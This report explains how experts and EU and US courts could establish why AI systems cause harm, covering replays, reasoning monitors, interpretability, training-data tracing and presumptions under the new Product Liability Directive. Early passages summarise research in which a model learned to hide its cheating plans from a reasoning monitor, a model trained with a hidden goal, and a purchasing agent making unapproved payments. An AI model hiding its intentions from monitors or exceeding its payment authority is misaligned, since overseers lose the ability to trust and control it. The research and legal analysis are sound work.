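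METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that written reasoning reveals more when the task is difficult. When models had to work through a complicated hint in writing, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. So a long calculation in the agent's transcript is probably informative about how it chose a supplier. But the agent could treat an email as approval without writing anything, because doing so takes very little reasoning.

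Training can make the written reasoning less reliable too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to leave those plans out and kept cheating. An expert who relies on written reasoning should therefore find out whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in that reasoning.

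### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes, looking for patterns that correspond to ideas or steps. They normally need access to the model's weights, and the developers own much of the software for this work.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. The tracing therefore showed that the model's explanation was wrong. But the researchers said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

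In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a known cause by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is encouraging for a customer's expert who gets full access, although four teams are a small sample and the researchers knew there was something to find.

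Internal evidence is much stronger if the expert can test it. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever the agent treats an email as approval. The expert could suppress the pattern and replay the payment. If the number of unapproved payments in 4,000 runs fell from 60 to 5, and suppressing other patterns of similar strength had no effect, that would be good evidence that the pattern helped cause the unapproved payments.

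### Tracing behaviour to the training data

When the question is why the model learned to behave as it did, the expert needs the training data and perhaps the weights.

The simplest method is to search for matching text. In 2025, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that data within seconds. It can show that a sentence was in the data, but not that the sentence caused the answer.

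Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced a model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2025) found that the examples with the most influence on a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. An ordinary text search was better at finding the examples that did. A lawyer investigating why an agent skipped approvals may therefore find that the most influential training documents contain no instruction to skip them.

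The training data may even contain nothing recognisable as the cause. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model was trained on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked when both models had started from the same original model. If the developer trained the purchasing agent on another agent's output, an expert could read every line of that output without seeing why the purchasing agent became careless about approvals. Retraining it without those examples would be a better test, but would be expensive.

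### What would pass a court's reliability test

A US federal judge applying Rule 702 asks whether a reliable method supports the expert's particular conclusion. The judge can therefore admit a modest conclusion and exclude a more ambitious one drawn from the same method.

| Method | Probably admissible | Probably goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one input | The prompt raised the rate of unapproved payments | The integrator wrote the prompt carelessly |
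| Comparing versions | Skipped approvals became more common after the update | One particular training change was responsible |
| Written reasoning | The model wrote that the email counted as approval | The model had no other reason to pay |
| Internal activity | Suppressing a pattern reduced unapproved payments in tests | The pattern shows what the model intended |
| Training data | The data contained these examples | These examples caused the payment |

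Replays have the best chance because they are ordinary controlled experiments, with known statistics and results that the other side can check. An expert who interprets a model's internal activity without intervening on it would struggle to give an error rate for the model in dispute. An expert who relies on influence estimates would have the same problem, and few experts outside the developers have used them on the largest models.

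*Raine* is in a California state court, where different rules apply. Judges there exclude opinions that rest on speculation, and a new scientific technique must also be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. The general acceptance requirement could be a serious obstacle for internal analysis, since researchers still disagree about what it can explain. Arbitrators have no equivalent test unless the parties adopt one. They are more likely to hear the evidence and give it little weight than to exclude it, and the parties still have to pay for the expert.

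### When departure is enough

The customer can avoid most of this if the integrator guaranteed that the agent would never make a large payment without approval. The customer then needs only the contract, the payment record and evidence that no manager approved the payment. The integrator might argue that the customer's staff had switched the rule off, but the settings log should show whether they did.

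Even if the customer has to prove carelessness, the cause may lie outside the model. If the payment tool could run without approval and a competent integrator would have prevented that, a tribunal could find the integrator careless without learning why the model called the tool.

Showing that ChatGPT departed from its specification cannot decide *Raine* in the same way. Even if the court finds that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rule against enabling self-harm, the family would still have to prove that the breach was a substantial factor in Adam's death, and OpenAI would point to his circumstances and the help he was offered. Replays could show how often the model gives such answers, but not what Adam would have done if it had answered differently.

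A contract for an AI agent may also promise a maximum error rate, such as no more than one unapproved payment in 1,000. A single unapproved payment would then not prove a breach. The 1.5 per cent rate from the replays would not prove one either, because it applies to one unusual request and most of the agent's work may be easier. The customer's own payment records would be better evidence, and checking them does not require running the model. At the promised rate, 3,000 payments should include about three without approval, and there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of finding eight or more. Finding eight would therefore be strong evidence of a breach.

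## The European Union's rules on disclosure and presumed defects

A person hurt by an AI system often has no contract with the company that made it, so there is no promised error rate to check the system against. They also probably can't afford thousands of replays. Under new European rules, they can win without explaining why the system failed. The company has to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, or if the technical question is too hard for the injured person to answer, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. English criminal courts presume the opposite, that a computer was working properly, as they did in the subpostmasters' cases.

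The rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985. The new directive covers products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026. A robot sold before then normally stays under the old law, even if it hurts someone years later.

### Who can claim, and against whom

The directive counts software as a product, so Europe has largely settled a question that OpenAI and the families are still contesting in San Francisco. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if the manufacturer was careful. The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, is liable too if the manufacturer approved its use in the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer. Free open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied non-commercially.

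A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update that the manufacturer controlled.

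The customer in the purchasing dispute can't use these rules. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property and data that the owner uses only for work do not count. The customer is a company whose only loss was €180,000. The directive does not change contract law, so the customer still has to rely on its contract and on national law.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Several will probably be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,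 2026). By 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft.

If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Getting the evidence

A claimant who wants evidence from the company must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is much less than proving it. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company can also request evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs that evidence to answer the claim.

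The court can order a party to present its evidence in a form that is easy to use and understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could be the most useful power in an AI case, because without it a company could comply with a disclosure order by delivering raw sensor readings that only its own engineers can interpret.

National laws will differ on how much work a court can demand of a company. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing. A Danish court could therefore order a robot's maker to compile a timeline of a crash from several logs, while a Finnish court might not be able to. Even without fines, companies have a reason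 to comply, because a company that withholds evidence risks a presumption that its product was defective.

### Evidence that a company calls a trade secret

Under the directive, a company can't avoid disclosure just by calling something a trade secret. The court has to consider the legitimate interests of everyone involved. If it orders disclosure, it can protect the secret, for example by hearing part of the case in private or limiting who can read a document.

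The directive does not explain how a judge should weigh a secret the judge has not seen. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The applicant wanted to know how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

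The court held that the applicant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to what an expert learns by changing one input at a time.

If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must send the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A member state can't decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

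The ruling is about people's access to their own data, so it does not directly govern product liability claims, but judges in those claims could use the same procedure. For example, a robot's maker could send its detection settings to the judge, who would decide whether the injured person's expert may examine them. The judge might well need an expert to understand the settings.

### What a court can presume

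The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, but five presumptions in the directive can replace proof of the defect or its causal link to the damage. The claimant always has to prove the damage.

| Condition | What the court presumes | How a company might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has to hand over | Defect | Bring other evidence that the product was safe |
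| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that the product complied after all |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Show that an outside event explains what looked like a malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causation | Show that something else caused the damage |
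| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Use logs or tests to show that the product was safe or did not cause the damage |

The rebuttals in the table are examples. The directive gives the defendant a right to rebut every presumption but does not specify how much evidence that takes.

The claimant does not have to show bad faith for the first presumption to apply, whereas US judges normally require it before imposing their harshest penalties for withheld evidence. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so this presumption may not apply to a company that never recorded anything.

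The last presumption is the most important for AI, and its effect depends on how sure a court normally has to be. In Germany, a judge must ordinarily be sure enough of a fact to have no serious doubt in practice. A claimant who can show only a 60 per cent chance of a defect would normally lose there, but could win under the presumption if "likely" means more likely than not. The presumption would add little in Ireland, where civil courts already ask what is more likely than not.

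National laws may also differ on when proof is "excessively" difficult. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which could make the presumption easier to use. The directive does not expressly allow states to vary this condition, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can.

### A robot hits a pushchair

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, worked through an example before the new directive existed. A city uses autonomous cleaning robots in a pedestrian area. A baby's colourful pushchair stands in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner while the baby's guardian looks in a shop window. A robot drives into the pushchair, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

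There are many possible causes. The robot's vision model may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner, perhaps because a recent update made it ignore detections it was unsure about. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the model, or hackers may have taken control of the robot. The city's staff may have failed to install an update or to supervise the robot properly.

The family can prove the injury and the damage on their own, photograph the banner, and perhaps find a witness who saw the pushchair standing still. But to find out what the robot detected, they need its logs, which often only the manufacturer has, and an expert who can read them.

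In the example, the expert might find that the pushchair was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, which would show that the robot had failed to detect it, but not why. If the raw sensor data looks normal, it is unlikely that anyone jammed the sensors. The pushchair could still have had its brake off and rolled suddenly towards the robot. The manufacturer might also show that the robot stops in an almost identical scene with slightly different lighting.

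Under the directive, the family's photographs and witness would probably make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer refused to hand over the logs, the court would presume that the robot was defective. If it complied, the family could argue that driving into a stationary pushchair is an obvious malfunction for a robot designed to avoid obstacles. The injury is typical of such a defect, so the court could also presume that the defect caused it. The family might win without anyone learning whether the update or the stickers caused the malfunction.

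The manufacturer's best evidence would be video of the pushchair rolling into the robot's path too late for it to stop. The test with different lighting is much weaker, since it shows only that the robot sometimes works. Running the recorded scene with 1,000 small changes in lighting would be more useful. If the robot failed to detect the pushchair in 200 of those runs, it would be hard to call safe. If it failed only once, the court would have to decide, without the help of any presumption, whether people are entitled to expect better.

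Some robots may have no list of detected objects, because a single model turns sensor readings directly into movements. The family would then probably need the presumption for excessive difficulty. Suppose the evidence supports a 45 per cent chance that the cause was a fault in a supplier's vision model, a 35 per cent chance that it was a fault in the manufacturer's own software, and a 20 per cent chance that it was a rolling pushchair. The customer's negligence claims failed on the same odds in the first version of the purchasing dispute. But a robot manufacturer is also liable for defective components it chose to include, so the family can add the first two figures and show an 80 per cent chance that the robot was defective.

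If the robot was defective, the manufacturer must compensate the family in full even if the vandals' stickers contributed. If the guardian owns the pushchair, their failure to set the brake could reduce the compensation for it. That failure does not seem to reduce the baby's compensation, because the directive allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of someone they are responsible for, and a baby is not responsible for its guardian. National law would govern a claim that the city's staff supervised the robot carelessly, and the family would have to prove fault.

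### What companies have to record

Disclosure is most useful if the system kept a log. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A provider must also report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, to a national authority. It normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. It must not alter the system before telling the authority if the change could affect a later investigation of the cause.

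Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new dates that followed in July 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging by stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging by AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
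| Reporting of serious incidents by providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Reporting of serious incidents by developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the rule requiring providers of high-risk systems to report incidents is in a later chapter. But Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how an authority could enforce the reporting rule before the delay ends.

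The cleaning robot probably falls outside both duties because it is a machine. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a separate list in the AI Act, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the reason, which was to avoid overlap with the EU's machinery rules. EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, says the technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery will come through a further act under those rules. The baby's slight injury might not count as a serious incident anyway.

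The purchasing agent does not seem high-risk either, since buying supplies is not one of the listed uses. The customer would have to rely on the contract for logging duties.

Even when the logging duties apply, the six-month retention period is short compared with the time allowed for a claim. The directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company could therefore lawfully delete its log long before a claim arrives. It would then have no log to disclose and little evidence to rebut a presumption based on an obvious malfunction or on excessive difficulty in proving the claim. A careful company would keep the log for longer, at least after any collision.

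### Whether courts should presume a defect

The main argument for the presumptions is that manufacturers know more about their products than claimants do. According to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, this imbalance has long held back claims over complex technology. A family with a damaged pushchair cannot pay for anything like the Horizon trial. The manufacturer already has the engineers, the model and the data, so it can usually investigate for much less.

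The presumptions also give companies a reason to keep good records. Suppose there are 100 similar collisions, and in each the evidence available to the victim shows a 60 per cent chance of a defect. A court that required near certainty would reject all 100 claims, including about 60 good ones. If the court presumed a defect instead, manufacturers would pay for all 100 collisions, including about 40 that no defect had caused. If they could use logs to disprove a defect in half of those 40, they would make only 20 wrong payments.

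The main argument against the presumptions is that the manufacturer would make those 20 payments for harm its product did not cause, because it could not prove otherwise. In its comments on the German bill, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's state governments, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially those that make components. Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, also criticised the extension of product liability to software in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026).

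Companies may also settle weak claims to avoid the cost of disclosure. A manufacturer that expects to spend €50,000 on lawyers and experts has good reason to pay a family €5,000, whether or not its robot was defective. Companies settle weak claims without presumptions too, but presumptions make it riskier to refuse a settlement.

Courts may also learn less about why systems fail. Member states must publish final appeal judgments in cases under the directive, but a judgment that rests on a presumption may contain nothing that would help another manufacturer prevent a similar collision. A private settlement would contain even less. That seems acceptable if it means an injured child is compensated, since the child's lawyers are badly placed to do safety research and regulators are better suited to finding the cause.

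### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped some companies too. It would have covered claims outside contract in which the claimant has to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, if the claimant proved the fault and showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

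That might have helped the customer in the purchasing dispute, which has no contract with the model's developer. The customer would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, and some national laws do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

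Companies can write similar rules into their own contracts. The customer and the integrator could agree that the tribunal will presume the agent paid without approval if the integrator does not produce the agent's full transcript within 30 days of a disputed payment. The integrator would want the right to rebut this presumption, and a promise from the developer to supply its records in time.
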